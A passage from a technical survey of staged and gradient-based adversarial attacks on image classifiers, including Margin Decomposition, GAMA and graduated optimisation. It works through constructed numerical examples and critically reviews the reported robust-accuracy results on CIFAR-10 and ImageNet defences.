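With more than two classes, the cross-entropy gradient averages the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, while the margin gradient uses only the direction towards the most probable wrong class. The two gradients are almost parallel when that class has nearly all of the wrong classes' total probability. Its share of that total is 29% in Liu and colleagues' correctly classified image and 88% in their misclassified image. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin would therefore probably change the direction more for the correctly classified image.

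The margin and DLR are not parallel in general, but they become so near the decision boundary. For a correctly classified image, $z_{\pi_1}$ is the true class's logit $z_y$, and differentiating DLR gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - t\,\nabla_x z_y - (1-t)\,\nabla_x z_{\pi_3}}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}, \qquad t = \frac{z_{\pi_2} - z_{\pi_3}}{z_y - z_{\pi_3}}$$

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, $t$ is 0.5, so DLR puts as much weight on lowering the third logit as on lowering the true one. When the second logit reaches 4.9, $t$ is 0.975 and the direction is almost the same as the margin's, $\nabla_x z_{\pi_2} - \nabla_x z_y$.

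This fits what Antoniou and colleagues found on 25 robust models. Compared with using the better of the two losses alone, switching from the margin to DLR changed robust accuracy by between −0.06 and +0.04 points. They attribute the lack of effect to the similarity of the two formulas. By the same comparison, switching from cross-entropy to the margin lowered robust accuracy on every model, by 0.42 to 2.64 points.

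### A worked example in one dimension

The following example is a constructed illustration with invented numbers, inspired by the sketch of imbalanced gradients that Ma and colleagues drew. The input is a single number $x$, which starts at 0 and may go anywhere from −2 to 2. Class 1 is the true class, and its only rival is class 2. The logits are

$$z_1 = 2.2 - x, \quad z_2 = 1 - 0.5x \qquad \text{for } x \ge -0.5$$

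$$z_1 = 2.7, \quad z_2 = 1.25 - 1.5(x + 0.5) \qquad \text{for } x < -0.5$$

The margin $z_2 - z_1$ is therefore $-1.2 + 0.5x$ on the right-hand piece and $-2.2 - 1.5x$ on the left-hand piece. To the right of 0, it rises slowly and is still negative at $x = 2$. To the left, it falls to −1.45 at $x = -0.5$, then climbs steeply and becomes positive at about $x = -1.47$. At the start, the two terms of the margin have slopes of opposite sign, −0.5 and +1, which is the kind of conflict that the Gradient Imbalance Ratio measures in a real network.

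Each attack below takes five sign steps of 0.4:

| Losses in order | Position after each step | Final margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps on the margin | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | −0.2 | fails |
| Two on $z_2$, three on the margin | −0.4, −0.8, −1.2, −1.6, −2.0 | +0.8 | succeeds |
| One on $z_2$, four on the margin | −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 | −0.6 | fails |
| Three on the margin, two on $z_2$ | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 | −1.0 | fails |
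| Two on $-z_1$, three on the margin | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | −0.2 | fails |

The first stage has to maximise the right term of the margin. Maximising $-z_1$ alone sends the attack in the same wrong direction as the full margin, because $-z_1$ already dominates the margin at the start. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin would not help either, because the two losses give the same steps when there are two classes.

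The first stage also has to be long enough to cross $x = -0.5$, where the slope of the margin changes sign. After one step on $z_2$, the attack is at −0.4, and steps on the margin move it back. After two steps, it is at −0.8, and steps on the margin move it on to an error. A larger step size could also work, since a single step of 0.8 from 0 crosses −0.5. The successful run first lowers the margin from −1.2 to −1.4, so an attacker who rejected every step that lowered the margin would never find the error.

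The reversed order fails because it runs out of steps. From $x = 1.2$, the attack would need seven steps on $z_2$ to reach an error, for a total of ten instead of four. With a longer second stage, either order would work in this example. Five steps on $z_2$ alone would also succeed, because both losses rise to the left of −0.5. The example shows that changing the first direction can help, but it does not show that the attack must return to the margin.

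Whether a schedule helps depends on the model, and a small change to the classifier reverses the result. Let $z_2$ be $1 - 0.5x$ everywhere, and let $z_1$ be $2.2 - 1.2x$ for $x \geq -0.5$ and $2.8$ for $x < -0.5$. The single-loss attack, with five steps on the margin, now ends at $x = 2$ with a margin of $+0.2$, which is a misclassification. The staged attack, with two steps on $z_2$ and then three on the margin, ends at $x = -2$ with a margin of $-0.8$ and fails.

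### Why random starts are a poor substitute in many dimensions

In the original example, an attacker could keep the margin loss and start from a random point instead. The margin attack succeeds from any start below −0.5, which covers 1.5 of the 4 units, so a uniform random start succeeds 37.5% of the time. With five random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 90%, and with ten it is about 99%.

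The odds can be much worse for an image. Suppose the margin behaves as in the example, but along a direction that changes all 3,072 pixel values at once, each by up to $\varepsilon$. To enter the region from which the margin attack succeeds, the pixel values must move in that direction by an average of $\varepsilon/4$, just as $x$ had to move a quarter of the way from 0 to −2. Uniform random noise moves some values the right way and others the wrong way, so the average nearly cancels. Its standard deviation is

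$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3d}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3 \times 3072}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{96}$$

Random starts will practically never reach the required average of $\varepsilon/4$, which is 24 standard deviations away. A sign step on the right loss moves every value in the right direction, so a single step of $\varepsilon/4$ reaches the edge of the region.

This is an extreme case. If only a few pixel values matter, noise has a fair chance of moving them far enough, and several successful regions are easier to hit than one. Still, the calculation may explain why Ma and colleagues' 100 random restarts achieved so little on models with imbalanced gradients. Unlike random restarts, their staged attack steers the starting point of its second stage.

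### Continuation and graduated optimisation

Researchers used staged objectives to escape poor local optima long before adversarial attacks existed. The general method, called continuation, solves an easy version of a problem and then gradually changes it into the real one. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009) describes it with a family of cost functions $C_\lambda(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the quantities to adjust. $C_0$ is easy to minimise, and $C_1$ is the function that matters. The method minimises $C_0$, then raises $\lambda$ in small steps, each time moving $\theta$ to the nearby minimum of the new function. Chemists have used it to approximate the shapes of molecules. The paper notes that the general method does not guarantee reaching the global optimum.

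In graduated optimisation, the easy versions are smoothed copies of the real function. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) credits the computer vision researchers Blake and Zisserman with first setting out the idea explicitly, in 1987, as "graduated non-convexity". *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Viewpoint of Graduated Optimization* (2023) still describes the method as a popular heuristic that may lead to the global minimum.

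Hazan and colleagues smooth a function $f$ by averaging it over a ball of radius $\delta$:

$$\hat f_\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,[f(x + \delta u)]$$

Here $u$ is a random point in the ball of radius 1. Computing the average exactly would take too much computation in many dimensions, so the algorithm takes the gradient of $f$ at a random nearby point. On average, this gradient equals the gradient of $\hat f_\delta$. The first stage uses a radius $\delta$ of half the diameter of the allowed set. Each later stage halves the radius, starts where the previous one ended and searches only within $1.5\delta$ of that point.

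Smoothing would solve the one-dimensional example without changing the loss. At $x = 0$, the margin averaged over a radius of 2 has a slope of −0.25, which points left towards the error. The smoothing must be wide enough to include the steep left-hand piece, because with a radius of 0.5 the slope is +0.5, as in the original function. The algorithm must also average gradients before taking their sign. Of the random points within 2 of the start, 62.5% have a gradient that points right, so the sign of a single sampled gradient would usually be wrong.

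Hazan and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the global minimum with high probability if $f$ meets two conditions, which they call $\sigma$-niceness. (An attacker would take $f$ to be minus the loss.)

- For every minimum of the function smoothed at radius $\delta$, there is a minimum of the function smoothed at $\delta/2$ that is no more than $\delta/2$ away.
- Within $3\delta$ of its minimum, the smoothed function is $\sigma$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction at least as strongly as a bowl with curvature $\sigma$.

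The proof tracks the minimum as the smoothing radius halves from stage to stage. If the next radius is $\delta'$, the current stage runs until it is within $\delta'/2$ of its own minimum. By the first condition, the next minimum is within $\delta'$ of the current one, so the next stage starts at most $1.5\delta'$ from its target. The second condition makes the function bowl-shaped within $3\delta'$ of that target, so gradient steps lead to it. When the radius is small enough, the smoothed function is almost identical to $f$.

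The theorem also requires a limit $L$ on how fast $f$ can change. To come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest value, the algorithm needs a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/(\sigma^2\epsilon^2)$, apart from logarithmic factors. The constants are large, so with $L = \sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bound in the proof is more than 200 million evaluations, although the algorithm might need far fewer in practice. If the algorithm can use only the function's values, as in some black-box attacks, the bound also grows with the square of the number of dimensions.

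Attacks on deep networks often break the second condition. Many image classifiers are built from linear layers and ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, so their logits are piecewise linear in the pixels. If the margin is linear near its maximum and the maximum lies at a corner of the allowed set, averaging over a small enough ball leaves it linear. A linear function has no curvature, so it cannot be strongly convex. The theorem therefore does not cover such attacks, but graduated optimisation may still help them. Smoothing works in the one-dimensional example, which breaks the condition in the same way. Hazan and colleagues leave open whether their conditions are necessary.

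Their experiment is closer to a staged attack than the theorem is, though it involves training a network instead of attacking one. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 30 units on small images of handwritten digits. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent often stalled at a high loss in what looked like a narrow valley. They then continued from the point reached after 50,000 steps, using smoothed versions of the loss. Progress resumed in leaps, which they believe were moves from one valley to another. Heavier smoothing gave faster progress but a worse final result, because the smoothed function differed more from the real one. Starting with heavy smoothing and then reducing it led to a much better solution than ordinary training.

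Most staged attacks lack the gradual change that continuation relies on. Switching from $z_2$ to the margin replaces one function with another in a single step, and the two functions' maxima may be far apart. Attacks that fade out a term or shrink the budget are closer to continuation.

### Curriculum learning

Bengio and colleagues proposed that a well-chosen order of training examples can act as a continuation method. A curriculum begins with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones. Formally, it gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 that never decreases and ends at 1. The entropy of the weighted examples, a measure of their diversity, must also keep rising.

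One experiment trained a network with three hidden layers in two stages to classify small grey-scale images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles. The network first trained on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. Different runs switched after 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 epochs (passes through the 10,000 training images), while a baseline trained on the full range from the start. Total training time was at most 256 epochs, and each setting ran with 20 random seeds. Switching at epoch 128 gave the lowest test error.

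The networks with a curriculum had seen more images in total, which could have explained their advantage. To check this, the team trained another network on both sets together from the start. Its test error was significantly higher than the best curriculum's, and training on the simple shapes alone also gave poor results. Both the second stage and the order of the stages therefore mattered.

Although the experiment also had two stages, it is only partly relevant to attacks. It measured errors on new images, and Bengio and colleagues say that a curriculum helped most on such test data, as a method that prevents overfitting would. An attack on a single image has no equivalent of test data because it succeeds or fails on the image it is changing, so only the curriculum's effect on the search applies.

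A curriculum also needs a way to tell which problems are easier, as when squares serve as a simpler case of rectangles. But the logit of the strongest wrong class is not a simpler case of the margin. It leaves out the true class and may be just as hard to maximise. Bengio and colleagues offer their link between curricula and continuation as a hypothesis, and their definition of a curriculum does not guarantee that training reaches a global optimum.

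### Variable neighbourhood search

The stationary-point argument resembles one in combinatorial optimisation, where the task is to choose among a finite number of arrangements. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A local search repeatedly makes small changes that shorten the route, such as reversing one stretch of it. The routes it can reach with one change form the neighbourhood of the current route. When none of them is shorter, the search is stuck, but a different kind of change might still shorten the route.

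Mladenović and Hansen (1997), in *Variable neighborhood search*, made this the basis of a general method. In its usual form, the method picks a random arrangement from a neighbourhood of the best one found so far and runs a local search from there. If the result is better, it becomes the new best arrangement and the method returns to the smallest neighbourhood. Otherwise, the method moves to a larger one. They showed its effectiveness by using it to improve an existing algorithm for the travelling salesman problem.

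Variable neighbourhood search changes the available moves but keeps the same objective, whereas a staged attack changes the objective. The best route is the best under every neighbourhood, so a search that has found it must be stuck under all of them. In a staged attack, the image with the highest margin does not necessarily have the highest cross-entropy, so being stuck under both losses is not reliable evidence of whether a better image exists.

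An attacker can use the same rule for accepting a new point, judging each stage by the margin regardless of which loss the stage used. In the one-dimensional example, the attacker would accept the result of two steps on $z_2$, which raise the margin from −1.2 to −1.0, and reject the result of one step, which lowers it to −1.4. This rule ensures that the margin never falls from one accepted point to the next, but it doesn't guarantee that the attack finds an error.

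Variable neighbourhood search has a similarly limited guarantee. If it checks the neighbourhoods systematically, it ends at an arrangement that no change in those neighbourhoods can improve. That arrangement is guaranteed to be the global optimum only if the neighbourhoods are large enough to include a better arrangement whenever one exists. An attacker cannot exhaustively check neighbourhoods that large for an image with thousands of pixel values.

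### Block-wise and sequential optimisation

Block-wise optimisation divides the variables into groups and improves one group at a time while holding the others fixed. An attacker could apply it by changing each region of an image in turn, then repeating the cycle. If the function to maximise is smooth and concave, each group has a unique best setting given the others, and the constraints limit each group separately, then repeatedly maximising exactly over each group leads to the global maximum. Without concavity, comparable conditions guarantee only a stationary point, where no small allowed move raises the function to first order.

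The $\ell_\infty$ budget satisfies the condition on constraints, but the Euclidean budget does not. Even in the $\ell_\infty$ case, a global maximum is not guaranteed, because the loss of a deep network is generally not concave in the pixels. The staged attacks described so far also divide up the objective instead of the image. Every stage may change every pixel value, so guarantees for block-wise optimisation do not apply.

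Training a deep network one layer at a time is another example of sequential optimisation. Each layer first learns to model its input without labels, and the resulting weights become the starting point for training the whole network. Hinton and co-workers introduced this method in 2006. According to Bengio and colleagues, there were no good algorithms for training fully connected deep networks before then. Erhan and co-workers later found that starting this way improved training error only slightly but test error substantially. As with curricula, most of the measured benefit was on new data, so this result is weak evidence that a similar sequence would help an attack find a higher maximum.

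## What happens when one logit is attacked before the margin?

The margin is the sum of two terms, the largest wrong-class logit $z_{\max}$ and the negated true-class logit, and an attacker usually can't tell in advance which term's gradient points the wrong way. Margin Decomposition, the two-stage attack that Ma and colleagues designed for imbalanced gradients, therefore alternates between them. Each run first maximises one term alone and then the full margin, and the next run starts with the other term.

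### The two stages

Let $N$ be the number of steps in a run, $N_1$ the step at which the loss changes, and $r$ the number of the run, counting from 1. The loss at step $k$ is

$$L_k^r = \begin{cases} z_{\max} & \text{if } k < N_1 \text{ and } r \text{ is even} \\ -z_y & \text{if } k < N_1 \text{ and } r \text{ is odd} \\ z_{\max} - z_y & \text{if } k \ge N_1 \end{cases}$$

The main tests use $N = 100$ and $N_1 = 20$. Every run starts from fresh random noise within the budget, and the attack keeps the image with the highest loss from any step of any run. If that loss is the margin, the attack can't lose a misclassification found in the opening stage.

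In the one-dimensional example, the attack failed when it started with $-z_1$ and succeeded when it started with $z_2$. An attacker who doesn't know the shape of the logits therefore needs at least two runs, one starting with each term.

Ma and colleagues attacked one logit first because this can rebalance the gradients. They tracked the Gradient Imbalance Ratio (GIR) over 20 steps on five images, using the defence Adversarial Interpolation. Maximising the margin, $z_{\max}$ or $-z_y$ lowered the ratio within a few steps, but only $z_{\max}$ brought it steadily down towards 1. Five images is a small sample. Also, at a ratio of 1 the two terms dominate equally, but their sum may still point away from an error.

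### A step size of twice the budget

The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$ and falls along a cosine curve, then jumps back to $2\varepsilon$ when the loss changes:

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} \varepsilon\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{(k-1)\pi}{N_1}\right) & \text{if } k < N_1 \\[2ex] \varepsilon\left(1 + \cos\dfrac{(k-N_1)\pi}{N-N_1}\right) & \text{if } k \ge N_1 \end{cases}$$

With a budget of 8/255, the formula gives these values:

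| Step | Loss | Step size, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one logit | 16.0 |
| 11 | one logit | 8.0 |
| 19 | one logit | 0.4 |
| 20 | margin | 16.0 |
| 40 | margin | 13.7 |
| 60 | margin | 8.0 |
| 80 | margin | 2.3 |
| 100 | margin | 0.0 |

The budget allows each pixel value a range 16/255 wide, so a step of 16/255 takes the value to one of its limits from anywhere in that range, unless its gradient is exactly zero. At step 20, almost every pixel value jumps to a limit, and the sign of the margin's gradient determines which one. The single-logit stage therefore affects the margin stage only through the signs of the margin's gradient at the point where the single-logit stage ended.

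Ma and colleagues describe their attack as a form of initialisation, which fits because of the step size. The first stage determines the point at which the margin's gradient is computed, and a step based on that gradient then moves the attack to a corner of the allowed set.

### One target class at a time

The multi-targeted version replaces $z_{\max}$ with the logit $z_t$ of a chosen wrong class. It runs the two stages for each wrong class and keeps the strongest result. On CIFAR-10, there are nine wrong classes, so the attack takes 900 steps per image.

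The printed pseudocode raises $r$ only after a full round of target classes. The main test has one round, so its results cover only one of the two openings. Following the pseudocode, all nine runs would have $r = 1$ and open by lowering $z_y$, so the attack would never maximise $z_t$ alone. If the code counts $r$ from zero, every run would open by maximising $z_t$ instead.

Ma and colleagues also built an ensemble to compete with AutoAttack. It keeps two of AutoAttack's components, Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and FAB, but replaces targeted DLR with the multi-targeted version of Margin Decomposition and Square Attack with the untargeted version. Without Square Attack, the ensemble has no component that works without gradients, and it loses the check that RobustBench uses to flag suspicious models.

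### Results against other untargeted attacks

A preprint version of the paper tested Margin Decomposition on 17 CIFAR-10 defences at 8/255 and compared it with PGD on cross-entropy, PGD on the margin, Auto-PGD on DLR, and Output Diversified Initialization (ODI). Margin Decomposition gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 17. It beat the next-best attack by 0.54 to 1.96 points on 11 defences and by more than 2 points on the other six. The largest difference was 6.41 points, on the defence Sense, where robust accuracy was 46.32% under ODI and 39.91% under Margin Decomposition.

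The journal version, published in 2023, covers 20 CIFAR-10 defences and four ImageNet models. It also adds FAB to the untargeted rivals, which removes much of the lead on the most imbalanced defences:

| Defence | Best rival in the preprint | Best rival in the journal version | Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 50.85% (ODI) | 43.96% (FAB) | 45.07% |
| Sense | 46.32% (ODI) | 42.24% (FAB) | 39.91% |
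| Bilateral | 44.73% (ODI) | 43.79% (FAB) | 39.39% |
| Feature Scattering | 44.89% (ODI) | 43.78% (FAB) | 42.16% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% (PGD) | 45.32% (PGD) | 44.70% |

On Adversarial Interpolation, a lead of 5.78 points became a deficit of 1.11. On Sense, the lead fell from 6.41 points to 2.33. The largest remaining lead is 4.40 points, on Bilateral. (The journal prints 4.11, which doesn't match the robust accuracies beside it.)

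Two of the 20 rows, for the defences MMA and Dynamic, repeat most of each other's figures and look mixed up. Margin Decomposition leads on 17 of the other 18. Its lead is less than one point on ten of them, between one and two points on four, and more than two points on three.

FAB uses a single objective, but its perturbation may exceed the budget before FAB shrinks it again. Ma and colleagues found that FAB's early steps outside the budget also lowered the GIR, and they give this as the reason for the large steps in their own attack. FAB's success on these defences means that an attacker can overcome imbalanced gradients without changing the loss.

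On the four ImageNet models, at a budget of 4/255, the lead over the best rival was between 0.97 and 1.47 points. The team left out FAB, which had narrowed the gap on CIFAR-10, because it required too much computation. They also report that Margin Decomposition alone beat AutoAttack on one vision transformer, reducing accuracy to 40.26% against AutoAttack's 41.78%. The AutoAttack figure came from the RobustBench leaderboard and may cover different test images. On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack did not match AutoAttack on any of the 20 defences.

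The journal version concludes that 11 of the models suffer from imbalanced gradients to some extent, because Margin Decomposition lowered their robust accuracy by over a percentage point more than the best rival attack did. The 11 include RST and UAT, two defences trained with extra unlabelled images. In the 2021 workshop version, Ma and colleagues had found drops of less than five points on these two and suggested that better starting points or more restarts might explain them. That more cautious reading still seems right, because a stronger attack can lower robust accuracy for many reasons, and an extra one-point drop doesn't identify imbalance as the cause.

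### Targeted attacks and ensembles

Margin Decomposition's lead shrinks further when every attack tries each wrong class in turn. In the journal version, multi-targeted Margin Decomposition and targeted DLR were within 0.06 points of each other on 16 of 20 defences. Targeted DLR was slightly stronger on seven defences. Margin Decomposition was stronger on the other 13, including the four with larger differences: 0.27 points on MMA, 0.57 on Feature Scattering, 1.07 on Sense and 1.52 on Bilateral.

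Adversarial Interpolation is the most instructive case, since it has one of the highest imbalance ratios:

| Targeted attack | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Margin towards each class | fixed at 0.8/255 | 66.30% |
| DLR towards each class | Auto-PGD, starting at 16/255 | 37.53% |
| Two stages towards each class | cosine, starting at 16/255 | 37.54% |

The two attacks that start with large steps perform equally well, although only one of them changes its loss. The fixed-step attack is almost 29 points behind. A single-loss attack with a suitable loss, step size and target matched the staged attack, even on a model where the staged attack should have its greatest advantage.

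The largest gain of Ma and colleagues' ensemble over AutoAttack was 0.40 points, on Feature Scattering, followed by 0.35 on Sense. They count their ensemble as stronger on 16 of 20 defences, but the printed accuracies support 15, with two ties and three defences on which AutoAttack is stronger. The sixteenth is Adversarial Interpolation, where the table gives the difference the wrong sign: accuracy was 36.55% under the ensemble and 36.46% under AutoAttack.

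Margin Decomposition therefore adds little for anyone who can run all of AutoAttack. It is useful as a single attack that needs little compute. A run takes 100 steps, compared with 4,900 for AutoAttack by the count in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*.

### Does the order matter?

Ma and colleagues tested the order of the stages only on Adversarial Interpolation. The success rates in the journal version count only images the model classified correctly before the attack. The proposed order broke 45.18% of these images, compared with 44.53% when the margin stage was left out and 43.17% when the stages were swapped. For the multi-targeted version of the attack, the three figures were 52.71%, 52.56% and 51.47%.

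The workshop version has the same experiment on an earlier design of the attack, with larger effects. Converted to robust accuracy, the untargeted results are:

| Schedule | Workshop version | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| One logit, then the margin | 45.33% | 45.07% |
| One logit only | 50.32% | 45.72% |
| The margin, then one logit | 51.59% | 47.08% |
| PGD with small fixed steps | 72.48% | 73.05% |

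The proposed order is the best in both versions, so order has some effect. In the journal version, however, most of Margin Decomposition's advantage over PGD on this defence remains when the stages are swapped. The attack beats PGD by 28 points in the proposed order and by 26 in the swapped order.

The margin stage probably mattered more in the workshop version because of the difference in step size. That version used a constant step of 16/255 in the single-logit stage and 2/255 in the margin stage. With steps of 16/255, pixel values keep jumping between their limits, so the attack needed the margin stage's smaller steps to settle. In the later design, the step size falls almost to zero within each stage, so the single-logit stage can settle on its own. Removing the margin stage weakened the attack by 0.65 points in the later design, compared with 4.99 in the workshop version.

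The workshop attack also had an unusual starting point. Before maximising one term, it took a single step of $2\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the other term, so a run that was about to maximise $z_{\max}$ began by raising the true class's logit. The one-dimensional example needs this move because raising $z_1$ takes the attack to the left, where the error lies. Replacing this start with random noise weakened the attack by 8.35 points, more than swapping the stages did (6.26). The later design went back to random noise, added the cosine step size, and reached nearly the same robust accuracy.

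All these comparisons use one defence, and in the journal version's own results FAB beats the staged attack on it. It would have been informative to repeat the experiment on a model with balanced gradients, where order should matter less if the argument from imbalance is right.

### How long should the single-logit stage last?

Ma and colleagues varied the single-logit stage from 5 to 50 steps, in increments of 5, within 100-step runs on the four most imbalanced defences. The attack was strongest at 20 steps on three defences and at 25 on the fourth, Bilateral, and it weakened towards both ends of the range. In the workshop version, which used 40-step runs, results were best when 20 to 30 of the steps attacked a single logit.

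The best length for the single-logit stage was thus about the same number of steps in both designs, although it was a fifth of one run and at least half of the other. This suggests that, as in the one-dimensional example, the stage needs enough steps to reach a useful region, regardless of how many remain for the margin.

Neither sweep includes a single-logit stage of zero steps. Ma and colleagues note that this would reduce the attack to ordinary PGD, but it would still use their cosine step size, so it would provide the control that the main comparison lacks. The sweeps also used four of the defences on which the team then reported its largest gains, while the PGD baseline kept one preset step size. This favours the staged attack somewhat, though choosing 20 steps over 25 is unlikely to matter much.

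### How much does the step size explain?

The main comparison changed the loss and the step size together, because PGD and ODI used a fixed step only a twentieth the size of the staged attack's initial step. Ma and colleagues also varied the initial step of the single-logit stage from 2/255 to 20/255. They found that larger values gave a clearly stronger attack, so they recommend an initial step of at least $2\varepsilon$.

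Step-size decay also matters. In Croce and Hein's comparison on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD outperformed attacks with fixed step sizes, including one with a step of $2\varepsilon$, the size at which Auto-PGD starts.

The workshop version allows a rough separation of the two effects, because it lists the components of AutoAttack one by one. These are the robust accuracies on the four most imbalanced defences:

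| Defence | Cross-entropy, fixed step | Cross-entropy, Auto-PGD | Margin, fixed step | DLR, Auto-PGD | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 72.48% | 69.36% | 67.92% | 49.43% | 45.33% |
| Feature Scattering | 68.64% | 62.03% | 57.10% | 48.96% | 43.12% |
| Sense | 59.86% | 54.80% | 57.67% | 48.41% | 40.64% |
| Bilateral | 60.95% | 58.26% | 57.82% | 43.11% | 39.82% |

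With cross-entropy, the better step size gains only 3 to 7 points, so large steps alone don't explain the result. Auto-PGD on DLR, also a single-loss attack, achieves 60% to 85% of the fall from fixed-step PGD to the two-stage attack. It is also 8 to 18 points stronger than the margin with a fixed step. The margin and DLR have nearly the same gradient direction close to the decision boundary, so much of that difference probably comes from the step size, though some may come from DLR's different direction farther away.

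Staging could therefore explain at most the 3 to 8 points between DLR and the two-stage attack here. That gap also reflects other differences, such as the special starting point.

A cleaner comparison appears in the journal version, in an experiment on label smoothing. Ma and colleagues ran Margin Decomposition with the margin as its only loss, next to the normal two-stage attack. They did this on networks that they had trained themselves:

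| Training | PGD | Margin only, same attack procedure | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 7.87% | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Adversarial | 47.25% | 48.47% | 46.31% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 48.67% | 48.37% | 46.60% |

On the network without adversarial training, the attack keeps almost all of its advantage over PGD even when it uses one loss throughout. The preprint cited a similar gap on such a network as evidence of imbalanced gradients, but attacking the margin with steps that start large and shrink is enough to close the gap.

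Staging lowers the robust accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks, by 2.16 points without label smoothing and by 1.77 points with it. These are the best estimates in the paper of what changing the loss adds, and they are far below the 28 points on Adversarial Interpolation. The gain is no larger on the smoothed network, where the gradients should be less balanced. So changing the loss seems to help for a more general reason than imbalance, perhaps because it leads the search to more varied places.

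The same experiment casts doubt on the idea that $z_{\max}$ is the better guide on a smoothed network. On the adversarially trained network with smoothing, maximising $z_{\max}$ alone left 52.19% accuracy, compared with 48.82% for $-z_y$ alone. Ma and colleagues present these results as consistent with their earlier finding that $z_{\max}$ alone could beat the margin, but the figures for this network are evidence against it.

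Random restarts are still a poor substitute. The journal version repeats the test with 100 restarts of 400 steps and removes each image once the attack succeeds on it. This corrects the earlier result on Bilateral, where restarts had seemed to make PGD weaker. Restarts now lower robust accuracy on all four defences, but only by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Those runs used a fixed step of 2/255, so we can't tell from them how well restarts would work with large decaying steps.

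### The same losses without gradients

The black-box attack SPSA, which Ma and colleagues also ran with their two-stage losses, offers a comparison in which the step size may matter less. Both versions used a batch size of 8,192 and 100 iterations. On 1,000 images, the error rates under attack were:

| Defence | SPSA | SPSA with the two-stage losses |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 24.8% | 40.3% |
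| Feature Scattering | 28.2% | 45.6% |
| Sense | 37.9% | 48.8% |

The model trained with Adversarial Interpolation misclassifies about 10% of images before any attack. Excluding those images, the two-stage losses roughly double the number that SPSA breaks. The gains of 11 to 17 points are far too large to be sampling noise in 1,000 images.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the choice of losses matters on imbalanced models, since the losses are the only change the team describes. But it doesn't isolate the effect of their order, because the team didn't report SPSA with the stages swapped or with $z_{\max}$ as its only loss.

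### Tests on newer models

The 2024 follow-up *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, which shares two authors with the original work, tested Margin Decomposition on 29 of the most robust CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Each untargeted attack had 100 steps, and the staged attack switched to the margin at step 25 of a single run.

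On every model, the two-stage attack gave a lower robust accuracy than attacking the margin alone with either ordinary PGD or Auto-PGD. It beat the better of those two by 0.68 to 1.95 points. Auto-PGD also starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$, so a small initial step can't explain the result. The return to $2\varepsilon$ partway through the run might explain it, because it lets the search move far across the allowed set a second time.

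The follow-up then applied the same two stages to probabilities instead of logits, maximising $P_{\max}$ or $-P_y$ before $P_{\max} - P_y$, where $P_{\max}$ is the largest wrong-class probability. The staged attack was again stronger on all 29 models than an attack that maximised $P_{\max} - P_y$ throughout, by 0.42 to 0.79 points. The gains are small but consistent, and the models were not selected for imbalanced gradients.

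These gains may not depend on splitting the margin into its two logits. The follow-up also tested the staged attack of Antoniou and colleagues, which never maximises one logit alone. Margin Decomposition was the stronger of the two on 18 models, weaker on ten and equal on one, and they never differed by more than 0.6 points. AutoAttack was stronger than Margin Decomposition on all 29 models, by between 0.04 and 0.68 points.

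## What happens when the problem is changed gradually?

Margin Decomposition changes its loss abruptly. Other attacks start with an altered problem and turn it into the original one over many steps, either by adding a term to the loss and gradually removing it or by starting with a perturbation budget larger than the allowed one and shrinking it.

### A margin loss with a fading term

The Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA, adds a fading term to the margin. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, define its loss as

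$$L = \max_{i \ne y} P_i(x') - P_y(x') + \lambda \,\| P(x') - P(x) \|_2^2$$

Here $P(x)$ is the list of all $K$ class probabilities for the clean image. The whole loss uses softmax probabilities instead of logits, so its margin has the same sign as the logit margin but a different size. The last term is the squared distance between the model's outputs on the perturbed and clean images, so it grows whenever the prediction moves away from the original in any direction.

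In a 100-step run, the weight $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls by 2 at every step, so it is 2 at step 25 and zero for the remaining 75 steps. Before the first step, the attack randomly moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget. The formula measures distance from the clean image, but the printed algorithm measures it from this noisy starting point. In the algorithm's version, the extra term has zero gradient at the start, so the first step follows only the gradient of the margin.

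### Why the extra term can improve the early direction

The gradient of the squared distance is

$$\nabla_{x'} \| P(x') - P(x) \|_2^2 = 2 \sum_{i=1}^{K} \big(P_i(x') - P_i(x)\big)\, \nabla_{x'} P_i(x')$$

The weight on each class is proportional to how much its probability has changed so far. The attack pushes a class up further if it has risen, and down further if it has fallen. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum. The margin, by contrast, considers only the true class and whichever wrong class is currently the strongest. Here is an example with invented probabilities:

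| | True class | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the clean image | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Probability now | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Weight from the margin | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight from the extra term at λ = 50 | −6 | −1 | +8 | −1 |
| Total at λ = 50 | −7 | 0 | +8 | −1 |
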